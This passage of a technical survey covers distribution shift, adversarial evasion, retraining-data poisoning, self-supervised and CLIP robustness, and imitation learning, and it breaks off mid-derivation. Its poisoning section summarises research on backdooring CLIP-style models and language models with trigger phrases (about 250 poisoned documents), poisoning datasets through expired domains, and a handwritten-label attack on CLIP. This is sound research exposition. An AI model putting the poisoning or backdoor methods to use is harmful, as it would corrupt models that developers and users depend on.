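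In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 2025 with 858,859 apps. They trained six kinds of model on apps from 2013 and did not retrain them afterwards. They also tested a method that selects 400 new apps a month for labelling and retrains the model on them. These are the F1 scores for models that use an app's permissions, code and other features visible without running it.

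| Test years | Six frozen models | Retrained with 400 labels a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.87 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.28–0.36 | 0.71 |

Retraining therefore prevented more than half of the decline, although the retrained method also started slightly better. How the labels are used also matters a lot. Another adaptation method with the same monthly budget had an F1 of only 0.21 in the last period.

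Malware authors probably caused only part of this decline. In these data, harmless apps changed more than malicious ones, especially in the structure of their code, as Android and its programming tools evolved. The frozen models' classification cut-offs were probably also out of date. In 2018–2025 their AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.85, so they ranked apps much better than you would expect from their F1 scores.

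The size of the decline depends on the data set. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, report striking differences between two widely used collections of Android apps from the same period. Kamol and colleagues also used a larger share of malware than some real settings contain, and took their labels from antivirus programs, which make mistakes.

A detector that does not learn from old labelled apps may stay accurate for longer. *Moirae* (2026) uses AI agents to run an app and judge its behaviour without training on labelled examples. Its accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 per cent on apps from 2017 to 2021, while one older detector's accuracy fell from 92 to 62 per cent. The new system's developers made this comparison themselves. The models behind the agents are also probably newer than the apps, so they may have learned about some of this malware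 during pretraining.

### What attackers do in practice

Most research on adversarial inputs assumes an attacker who computes gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which the attacker did so. They then obtained data from a security company whose neural network detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the network was uncertain about 9,000 pages, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades.

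This is weak evidence that gradient attacks never happen. The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any page wrongly classified as harmless with high confidence. Incident databases also include only attacks that someone noticed. The researchers write that they cannot yet prove their claim, but it is plausible because simpler attacks can take less effort. In a 2021 phishing competition, the teams that finished first and third relied only on their knowledge of web pages, and needed 320 and 608 queries to evade the detectors.

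A larger study of phishing, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also found attackers using simple changes. It tested seven detectors that compare a page's logo or layout with those of known brands. On about 451,000 real phishing pages, the detectors were much less effective than on curated data. Attackers evaded them by removing the logo, changing its colour or writing "facebook" in capitals. Small calculated changes to the pixels also worked when the researchers tried them, but phishers may have little reason to use them.

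How easily an attacker can adapt also depends on their access to the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that an intruder usually cannot see the parameters of a company's network monitor or send it test inputs. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first layers of Facebook's spam filter are meant to stop bulk attacks, including repeated queries, and the system delays its response, which makes probing harder. But an attacker who can submit inputs doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that such an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever works best.

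For a developer of a fraud or spam filter, this evidence favours spending on fresh labels and layered checks before robustness to tiny changes in the input. That order could change if software makes calculated attacks easy.

### Late and missing labels

Fresh labels arrive slowly. A card company learns of a fraud when a customer notices and reports it, which may take weeks. Until then, the fraudulent payment looks honest in the records. Suppose 40 per cent of payments with a new pattern are fraudulent, but customers have reported only a quarter of those by the time the company retrains. The recorded fraud rate is then 10 per cent. In the earlier example, a manual check was worthwhile only above 25 per cent, so the retrained model would approve these payments without one.

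Waiting 90 days before training on any payment would give most complaints time to arrive, but thieves could then use a new method for three months before the model was trained on an example of it. In the halving algorithm, this delay means that each of the 19 mistakes can be repeated on every similar payment that comes in before the first label arrives.

The company may never learn the true label of a payment it blocks. The lender's records on rejected applicants have the same gap, but here retraining can make it last. Suppose the model starts blocking the tiny petrol-station purchases that thieves use to test stolen cards. If the thieves move on, the company has no recent approved purchases to show that such payments are legitimate again. Some customers will complain about a declined card, but many will pay another way.

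As in the lender's experiment with random loans, the company can approve a random 1 per cent of the payments that the model would block, and give each a weight of 100 in training. If the model would block 10,000 payments a month and 60 per cent of them are fraudulent, the company approves 100 and gets a label for each. At £40 per fraud, the 60 frauds among them cost it £2,400. The company would still want to exclude very large payments from the experiment, so it would get no labels for the blocked payments on which errors cost the most.

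### People who adapt to a known rule

Honest people also respond to a model's decisions. Strategic classification is the study of models whose subjects change their own inputs to get a better result. In the standard version, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in *Strategic Classification* (2016), the developer publishes a rule $h$ first. A person with true features $x$ then presents the features

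$$x' = \arg\max_{z}\; \big[\,v\,h(z) - c(x,z)\,\big]$$

where $h(z)$ is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, $v$ is the value of approval to that person, and $c(x,z)$ is the cost of changing $x$ into $z$. The developer should choose the rule that works best on $x'$, the features people will present after they have seen it.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600, and that this cut-off correctly separates good borrowers from bad. Approval is worth £300 to each applicant, and raising a score by one point without becoming a safer borrower costs £7.50. Applicants will add up to 40 points, so everyone with a true score of 560 or more gets a loan. If the lender anticipates this and sets the cut-off at 640, only people with a true score of at least 600 can reach it. But good borrowers with scores between 600 and 639 now have to spend up to £300 each to get a loan.

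A lender that merely retrains would wait for loans to default, raise the cut-off a little, and wait again while applicants adjusted. A lender that anticipates how applicants will respond avoids those rounds, but it has to know roughly how much money or effort each change takes. It also has to distinguish changes that only raise the score from changes that also make the applicant more likely to repay, as paying off a debt may do.

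### Poisoning the data used for retraining

Attackers can poison the retraining data without supplying a single false label. Suppose the company sees 50 payments a month with a certain pattern, of which 20 are fraudulent. The fraud rate is 40 per cent, so the company checks them all. Thieves then make 40 payments with the same pattern on cards they legitimately control and pay the bills. Nobody disputes those payments, so they enter the training data as honest. The fraud rate in the records falls to

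$$\frac{20}{50+40} \approx 22\%$$

which is below the 25 per cent threshold, and the company stops checking. The thieves only changed the mix of examples, and can now choose when to exploit the result. In a spam filter that learns from users' reports, a spammer with many accounts could also supply false labels by marking their own messages as wanted.

Developers can limit how much any account contributes to training, test each new version on examples from trusted sources, and restore the old version if the new one does worse. But these safeguards reduce the benefits of continual learning. A limit on new accounts also slows learning about honest new customers, and an old set of trusted examples contains none of the latest frauds.

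Attackers may also target the drift detection tools that developers use to decide when to retrain. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) examine such attacks in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. They note that drift detectors differ from malware classifiers in purpose and technique, so attacks that work on a classifier may not work on a drift detector.

Frequent updates can make evasion harder, because a weakness that an attacker found last week may no longer exist. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion attacks are especially impractical against models that keep changing. Whether updating helps overall depends on whether attackers can influence the labels used in updates more easily than they can find new weaknesses.

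### Updates to approved medical models

Medical models seldom face opponents of this kind, but their makers still rarely let them update freely. Regulators review a fixed product, and reliable labels can take months when a diagnosis depends on a biopsy or on how a disease develops. A model that influences treatment can also distort its own labels. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and doctors prevent half of those cases. The records then show sepsis in 30 of the 100. A model retrained on those records would estimate the risk for similar patients at 30 per cent instead of 60, and doctors might stop giving them early treatment.

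The FDA lets makers agree updates in advance in a predetermined change control plan. Under its December 2024 guidance, the plan also includes an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each one.

A plan might, for example, let a maker retrain a scan reader on images from new types of scanner, provided that each version finds at least as many tumours on a separate test set and raises no more false alarms. This would address a covariate shift that the maker expected. The plan would not let the maker add a disease to the model's outputs if that changed the device's intended use. If doctors began to see a disease that the model had no label for, the maker would normally have to apply to the FDA again.

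## Whether self-supervised learning removes the limits

Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels, so developers can use a much more varied training sample, but it still minimizes average loss. How much it helps with novel and adversarial inputs therefore depends on whether the failures come from too little variety in the sample or from minimizing average loss.

### Masked prediction, contrastive learning and image-text matching

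Masked prediction works on images as well as on hidden words. A masked autoencoder (MAE) cuts a typical picture into 196 square patches, hides about 147 of them and predicts their pixels from the rest. If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ a hidden patch and $\hat x_i$ the network's guess, the loss is

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \|\hat x_i - x_i\|^2$$

A network that recognises a dog will fill in a missing leg better than one that doesn't, so training encourages it to represent dogs even without labels. But every patch has the same weight in the loss, so a tumour that occupies one hidden patch contributes less than 1 per cent of the scan's loss.

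Contrastive learning compares whole images. In SimCLR, a widely used version, the program makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping it, blurring it and changing its colours. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers $z$, and training pulls the two copies of one picture together while pushing different pictures apart:

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s(z_i,\, z_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(z_i,\, z_j)/\tau}}$$

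Here $z_i'$ is the other copy of the same picture, $s$ measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The sum includes $z_i'$ and the copies of other pictures. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5, $z_i$ and $z_i'$ have a similarity of 0.9, and three copies of other pictures each have a similarity of 0.1 to $z_i$. The fraction is then 0.62 and the loss 0.47. If the similarity between $z_i$ and $z_i'$ fell to 0.5, the loss would rise to 0.85.

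Contrastive learning needs no labels, but people still decide which differences the network should ignore. If the colours of the training images are changed at random, the network learns to discard colour. It can still tell dogs from chairs, but it becomes worse at judging whether a patch of skin is inflamed.

Image-text matching applies the same loss to pictures and their captions. One network encodes the picture, another encodes the text, and training makes each picture more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and vice versa. OpenAI trained CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, on 400 million pictures with text from the web. To classify a photograph with CLIP, a developer writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog", and picks the one that matches best. Adding "a photo of a fish" takes a few seconds and no retraining,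 but without that sentence, a photograph of a fish is still classified as a cat or a dog.

Captions are a loose form of label, since a person wrote each one and often named what the picture shows. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and found that 94 per cent of the texts contained the name of the correct class. Image-text matching is therefore closer to supervised learning than masked prediction is, although nobody had to agree on a list of classes or check the captions.

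### Comparisons on the same images

Most self-supervised models also train on more data than the supervised models they are compared with, so a plain comparison cannot separate the effect of self-supervision from the effect of more data. Dünkel and colleagues avoided this problem in part of CNS-Bench, their test with generated changes of weather and style. They compared versions of one network design, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The self-supervised versions were first trained without labels on the standard ImageNet pictures, then fine-tuned with labels. Among the self-supervised methods, MoCo is contrastive, and DINO trains a network to agree with a slowly updated copy of itself on different crops of a picture.

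The table gives each model's loss of accuracy under the changes, divided by the loss of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Lower is better.

| Pretraining | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 0.926 |
| MAE, ImageNet | 0.732 |
| MoCo, ImageNet | 0.669 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.636 |
| Supervised, a larger labelled collection | 0.722 |
| Supervised, ImageNet, newer training recipe | 0.610 |

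All three self-supervised methods did much better than the ordinary supervised one on the same pictures. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining helps more than additional labelled data, which holds for DINO and MoCo but not for MAE. The last row weakens the case further, because a supervised transformer of the same size, trained with a newer recipe, beat every self-supervised version. The large gap between the first row and the others may reflect an old training recipe as much as the use of labels.

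Fine-tuning also makes it hard to see what pretraining contributed. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) isolated that contribution by freezing each network after pretraining and training only a new last layer. They tested one supervised method, three methods that match altered copies of a picture, as SimCLR does, and four kinds of autoencoder, which compress a picture and reconstruct it.

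Shi and colleagues' most revealing test used pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and the task was to classify the photograph. In training, a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with an aeroplane, so a network could get every answer right from the digit alone. In the test, the pairs were random. The researchers fitted one final layer to the original training pictures and another to pictures with random pairs. They did the same for two datasets with natural shifts, one of tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital and the other of satellite photographs scored on the worst-performing group.

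| Test and data for the last layer | Altered-copy methods | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and photographs, original data | 51.3% | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| Digits and photographs, shifted data | 86.1% | 79.9% | 51.5% |
| Tissue images, original data | 81.0% | 55.2% | 79.4% |
| Tissue images, shifted data | 89.8% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| Satellite images, original data | 22.3% | 15.5% | 28.7% |
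| Satellite images, shifted data | 29.6% | 22.8% | 35.6% |

All three kinds of network did no better than guessing when their last layer was fitted to the original digits and photographs. The self-supervised networks had kept the information about cars and aeroplanes, but the last layer relied on the digit because it was easier to use. The supervised network had lost that information, so even a new last layer could not recover it. Self-supervision therefore kept the information needed to avoid the shortcut, but the developers still needed examples without the shortcut to make use of that information.

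Self-supervised learning had a smaller and less consistent advantage on the natural shifts. On the tissue images, the altered-copy methods led by three points, a small lead given that results varied by one or two points between runs. On the satellite images, supervised training did better by six points. Shi and colleagues then selected the training images so that the hospital predicted the label perfectly, and the altered-copy methods' lead on the tissue images grew to between seven and eight points. This fits the digit test, where self-supervision helped most because the shortcut was perfect.

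Shi and colleagues also report that self-supervised networks are more stable. On the satellite images, their accuracy fell by 9 points after the shift, compared with 38 for the supervised network. But these falls imply that the supervised network scored about 73 per cent on familiar images and the self-supervised networks only about 39. The supervised network lost more because it started higher, and it was still more accurate after the shift. Self-supervised networks also become less stable under stronger changes. *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?* (2023) found a clear relation between the severity of the shift and their performance.

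### The dispute over CLIP

CLIP was a larger improvement. Most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12 points of accuracy on the new test images that Recht and colleagues collected, while CLIP models lost about 6. CLIP models also had high effective robustness, meaning that they were more accurate on sketches, artistic pictures and photographs of objects in odd positions than their accuracy on ordinary test images would suggest. Years of work on specialised training methods had not achieved this.

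CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways, and it was unclear at first which one made it more robust. Fang and colleagues tested the differences separately. To test the effect of captions, they trained a CLIP-style model on 463,622 photographs with their Flickr text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's models. Starting the CLIP-style model from OpenAI's text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

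Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet pictures alone showed little or no effective robustness, which suggests that the contrastive loss wasn't responsible for the gains. Changing the sentences that describe the classes didn't explain them either. Earlier work had ruled out the number of pictures alone, because training on a random subset of a collection lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

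The remaining possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was the variety of its training pictures. Fang and colleagues took about 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr, which are more varied than ImageNet, and trained a SimCLR network on the pictures alone. They then searched the captions for class names, labelled each picture whose caption named exactly one class, and fine-tuned the network on the resulting 1.7 million examples. This model scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent under five distribution shifts. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 per cent. The two models had similar effective robustness, although the SimCLR model used no language model.

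These experiments are strong evidence that the training pictures matter most, but the models were far less accurate than OpenAI's, and the captions or the loss could matter more at higher accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) places the experiments in a low-accuracy regime and treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

If varied training data makes CLIP robust, the main reason does not seem to be that the data includes pictures like those in the tests. CLIP's 400 million web pictures probably do include sketches and paintings much like the test pictures, so the tests may no longer contain anything novel. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) examined the effect of this similarity by removing every training picture that resembled the test pictures more closely than ImageNet's own training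 pictures do. The resulting models were not significantly worse, and were still far more robust than ImageNet models of the same accuracy.

But removing the closest matches to a test sketch can leave thousands of other sketches in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore removed whole styles. It used a classifier to find natural photographs in LAION, a large public collection of captioned web pictures, and trained CLIP models on those alone. It concluded that a significant part of CLIP's performance on other styles comes from having seen pictures in those styles. Both results can be true, because a model can benefit from having seen sketches without needing near-copies of the test sketches.

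*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compared several mixtures of training images. One contained almost only natural photographs, and another contained many styles but not the one used in the test. Training on the second mixture gave better results, so variety can help even with a style missing from the training data.

CLIP's robustness seems to come mainly from its more varied training sample, and doing without class labels matters because it makes such a sample practical to collect. A supervised model would probably gain in much the same way from equally varied labelled pictures. This is of limited help to a card company, because no existing records contain a fraud that will be invented next month, while sketches were already common on the web even though they were novel to ImageNet.

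### What fine-tuning can undo

A company that downloads a pretrained network usually fine-tunes it on its own labelled examples. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Andreassen and colleagues (2021) in which effective robustness fell almost steadily as fine-tuning went on.

Ananya Kumar and colleagues explained one way this happens in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Their argument works even in a very small model. Suppose a warning sign of fraud appears as $a$ in domestic payments and as $b$ in foreign ones. Pretraining has given both signs a weight of 1 in an internal feature, and a last layer multiplies that feature by $v$ to get a fraud score:

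$$\text{score} = v\,(w_a a + w_b b), \qquad w_a = w_b = 1$$

The correct score for either sign is 2. If the company freezes the feature and trains only the last layer on domestic payments, training gives $v = 2$, which is also correct for foreign payments.

If the company trains everything at once, starting from $v = 0$, both $w_a$ and $v$ change. With a squared loss and small steps, $w_a^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, and training stops when $v w_a = 2$, which gives $w_a \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx 1.25$. Domestic payments still get the correct score of 2. But no foreign payment appeared in the fine-tuning data, so $w_b$ is still 1, and the score for a foreign warning sign is only 1.25. The company would not notice, because its test payments are domestic too.

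Kumar and colleagues suggest training the last layer first and then the whole network. In the example, $v$ reaches 2 in the first stage, which brings the error to zero, so the second stage changes nothing. Over ten data sets with shifts, full fine-tuning was on average 2 points more accurate on familiar data than training only the last layer, but 7 points less accurate on shifted data. The two-stage method was more accurate than full fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data.

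Changing the order of training does not help if the fine-tuning examples contain a shortcut. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) argues that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to inputs outside the fine-tuning data but does not protect it from bias within those data. In a linear model, for example, each training step changes the weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight keeps the value from pretraining, which may well be a good one. But if the fine-tuning X-rays contain a hospital marker that predicts pneumonia, fine-tuning raises the marker's weight, whatever its value was after pretraining.

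Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a very small set of examples without the bias could give a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large and varied set with it. The digit test supports this, since a small amount of data with random pairs was enough to reveal what information the self-supervised networks had kept. A hospital with a pretrained network might therefore do better to spend its money on a few hundred balanced scans than on thousands collected for convenience.

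Pretraining reduces the harm done by randomly wrong labels. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) replaced 40 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 with wrong ones. A network trained from scratch on these labels scored 73.0 per cent on correctly labelled test pictures. One that had first trained with SimCLR on the same pictures without labels scored 82.8 per cent. Part of that gain came from more training, because pretraining also added 5 points when all the labels were correct. When 80 per cent of the labels were wrong, the gain was 30 points. Gains were smaller, between 4 and 6 points, when the errors came from human labellers, whose mistakes are less random.

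### Self-supervision against deliberate changes

For adversarial inputs, the early evidence was encouraging. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, had a network classify pictures and also say whether each had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The program knows the angle because it did the turning, so nobody has to label it. The texture of a zebra's coat may be enough to recognise a zebra, but not to tell whether it is upside down, so the second task should encourage the network to use shape. They added it to adversarial training:

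$$L = L_{\text{class}}(x', y) + 0.5\, L_{\text{rotation}}(x')$$

where $x'$ is the attacked picture. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 44.8 to 50.4 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell slightly, from 84.2 to 83.5 per cent. Without adversarial training, the extra task still helped with accidental damage, raising average accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures from 72.3 to 76.9 per cent.

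However, most of the robustness came from adversarial training. An ordinary network scored zero under the same attack, and the rotation task added less than 6 points to what adversarial training achieved alone. When Hendrycks and colleagues added the task to the stronger TRADES method, the gain was only 1.2 points. AutoAttack did not yet exist, so their main test used projected gradient descent, which can overstate robustness.

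Pretraining without adversarial training has not produced reliable robustness. Yagoda and colleagues claim good results for features from image generators trained without labels, but their scores against AutoAttack are inconsistent. One of their simplest classifiers correctly labelled 61 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures after 20 steps of projected gradient descent, but only 4 per cent under AutoAttack. With one type of last layer, adding more noise to the input raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 2 to 39 per cent but lowered it on unaltered ones from 88 to 73 per cent. The noise may be hiding the fine detail that attacks use, in which case the benefit has little to do with self-supervised training.

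We would expect this from the explanations of adversarial inputs. Masked prediction and contrastive learning both minimise an average loss on pictures that no attacker has altered. A faint pattern that helps SimCLR match two copies of a photograph is as useful as one that helps a classifier predict "dog", and neither loss penalises a network for depending on patterns an attacker can change.

Training on captions also creates its own weakness. Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that CLIP would classify an apple as an iPod if someone stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it. An attacker can do this with pen and paper, without computing any gradients. Captions of web pictures often repeat words written in the picture, so a model can lower its training loss by learning to read those words.

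### Attacks on shared encoders

Pretraining is expensive, so many companies build on the same few public encoders, the networks that turn an input into features. An attacker can download one of these encoders $E$ and look for a small change that moves its features as far as possible:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\|$$

This search uses no labels and no knowledge of what any company does with the features. If a hospital, a retailer and a car maker each add their own last layers to $E$, the same kind of change may disrupt all three systems. The attacker already has the largest part of each company's model, so access to the rest matters much less than it does for a purely private fraud model.

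*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes attacks of this sort that need neither the pretraining data nor the company's data and still work after the company fine-tunes the encoder. Some use a single pattern that works on many pictures, so the attacker does not have to repeat the search for each one.

A company can respond by fine-tuning its copy on attacked examples. Lei and colleagues report that an earlier method, Gen-AF, raised robust accuracy from 35.6 to 62.3 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.0 to 68.7 per cent. The fine-tuning also has to be repeated for each task. Their own defence combines two public encoders, both fine-tuned on attacked pictures, with a third that the company trains privately on clean ones. The system relies on either the public pair or the private encoder,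 whichever is more confident, since each should be more confident on the kind of input it was trained on.

They report large gains in robustness without the usual loss of ordinary accuracy. But much of the gain in ordinary accuracy comes from adding an encoder trained on the task's own images. On traffic signs, average accuracy rose from 79.2 to 94.5 per cent when they added an encoder trained on the signs to encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, which contains no traffic signs. When the task was CIFAR-10 itself, the average rose only from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent. Their threat model also assumes that the attacker works from the public encoder. An adaptive attacker who knew about all three encoders could instead look for a change to the input that makes the wrong branch confident.

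Christian Schlarmann and colleagues proposed in *Robust CLIP* (2024) to repair the encoder itself. Starting from the original encoder $E_0$, they train a new one, $E$, to give attacked pictures the features that $E_0$ gave the unaltered ones:

$$\min_E \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \|E(x+\delta) - E_0(x)\|^2\Big]$$

Training the new encoder requires no labels, and because its features stay close to the old ones, a company can swap it in without retraining the rest of its system. The new encoder is somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures. Its training also covers only the changes in $S$, which are small changes to pixels and do not include a handwritten label on an apple.

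### Adversarial pretraining

A developer with enough money could make the encoder robust from the start, and every later user would benefit. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that this works under certain conditions. The paper studies a simplified transformer trained on many small classification tasks. For each task, the model receives $N$ unaltered labelled examples in its input and classifies a new point, which an attacker may have moved. It adapts to a new task using only these examples, without changing its parameters.

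In every task, the features of the two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Only the orientation of the features varies between tasks. Without an attacker, the best weights for the features are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. With one, they are

$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tau$ increases with the size of the attack. Suppose there are two features, with means 1 and 0.1 and variances 1 and 0.01. The ordinary weights are 1 and 10, because the second feature, though faint, has very little noise. A classifier with these weights is right 92 per cent of the time, but only 52 per cent of the time if an attacker can move each point by 0.19. The robust weights for an attack of that size are 0.83 and 0.48. They give 85 per cent accuracy without the attack and 80 per cent with it.

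Kumano proves that, if the transformer has enough layers, adversarial pretraining leads it to apply the robust weights to tasks it has never seen. As the number of examples grows, its robust error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. A transformer pretrained in the ordinary way does not reach this minimum, even with unlimited tasks and examples, because the ordinary weights are the best ones for the loss it minimises.

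This result supports the idea that the loss has to change. But Kumano's pretraining tasks all have labels, so the result is about worst-case training and isn't evidence for self-supervision. The setting is also far simpler than real images or text, since every task has the same structure and the transformer lacks the non-linear attention used in practice. Robust prediction needed more examples than ordinary prediction to reach the same excess error, which would matter to a company with few labels.

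The fixed parameters may matter too. Yagoda and colleagues list three networks for CIFAR-10 that received adversarial self-supervised pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The networks correctly classified only 3, 6 and 18 per cent of attacked pictures. They are much smaller and older than current networks, and the list does not show how robust they were before fine-tuning. Still, the low scores suggest that a later user who fine-tunes in the ordinary way cannot count on keeping the robustness gained in pretraining.

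### Poisoned web data

Web-scale models are trained on billions of pages and captions that nobody has read, and anyone can publish more. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis trained CLIP-style models on 3 million captioned pictures, 300 of which they had tampered with. They pasted a small patch onto each of the 300 and gave it a caption naming a class of their choice. The trained model then tended to assign that class to any picture with the patch, a hidden response called a backdoor. Tampering with about three examples was enough to make the model misclassify one particular picture.

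An attacker can get poisoned pictures into a collection that developers already use. Public collections such as LAION are lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired, so an attacker can buy those domains and put poisoned pictures at the listed addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues calculated that for about 60 dollars, someone could have bought enough expired domains to control 40,000 pictures in a collection of 400 million. That is 0.01 per cent, the same share as in the patch experiment. Developers can block this method by recording a checksum for each picture and rejecting any that have changed, but they would also lose pictures that had only been resized.

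Training on more data doesn't necessarily protect a model from poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. If ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, adding more of them gives the model no evidence against the backdoor. The researchers tested only a harmless effect, and a backdoor more useful to an attacker might take more documents or might not survive later training.

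A company that builds on a poisoned encoder can inherit the backdoor along with the useful features. Testing on held-out examples would be very unlikely to reveal it, because none of the company's own images would contain the patch.

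## Whether reinforcement learning removes the limits for agents that act

Fine-tuning a pretrained encoder still relies on data that other people collected. An agent trained by reinforcement learning collects its own data, which can fix a weakness that supervised learning has when a model must act many times in a row.

### Errors that compound

Suppose a developer trains a car to steer by behaviour cloning, using recordings of a careful driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any views from its edge. If the trained policy steers slightly wrong, it causes its own distribution shift, because the car drifts towards the edge, where the policy has had little training and is more likely to err again.

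Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's in the states that the expert visits, and let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved that

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the cloned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's. The number of steps counts twice because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make a mistake and more time to pay for it. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the extra cost is at most 1.

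If the policy trains on states that it reaches itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

$\epsilon$ is the error rate on the policy's own states, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, $u$ might be 1, and the extra cost is at most 0.01. If one mistake sends the car over a cliff, $u$ could be 100, and the bound is 1 again. The comparison also assumes the same error rate in both cases, although steering back from the edge of a lane may be harder to learn than staying in the middle.

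*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), a method that provides these corrections. The developer first trains a policy on the expert's recordings and lets it act. The expert then labels every state the policy reached with the action they would have taken there. The developer adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats.

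One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Cloning a human player did not improve with more laps of data, because most of the laps were alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger training, each adding one lap of data, the kart never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and the recordings contained no example of getting unstuck.

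DAgger is still supervised learning, since every example has a correct action as its label. The only difference is that it adds examples during training instead of using a fixed sample. This requires an expert to label states throughout training and a partly trained policy to act in the environment.

### When cloning is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that cloning often performs much better than the $T^2$ bound suggests. That bound takes the per-step error rate as given, but a policy trained on complete demonstrations has to match the expert throughout each one.

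Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the set $\Pi$ of candidate policies contains the expert's. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a share $p$ of demonstrations has a chance of at most $e^{-np}$ of matching all $n$ demonstrations in the training data. The argument used earlier for a finite set of classifiers then shows that, with probability at least $1-d$, every candidate that matches them all has

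$$p \le \frac{\ln|\Pi| + \ln(1/d)}{n}$$

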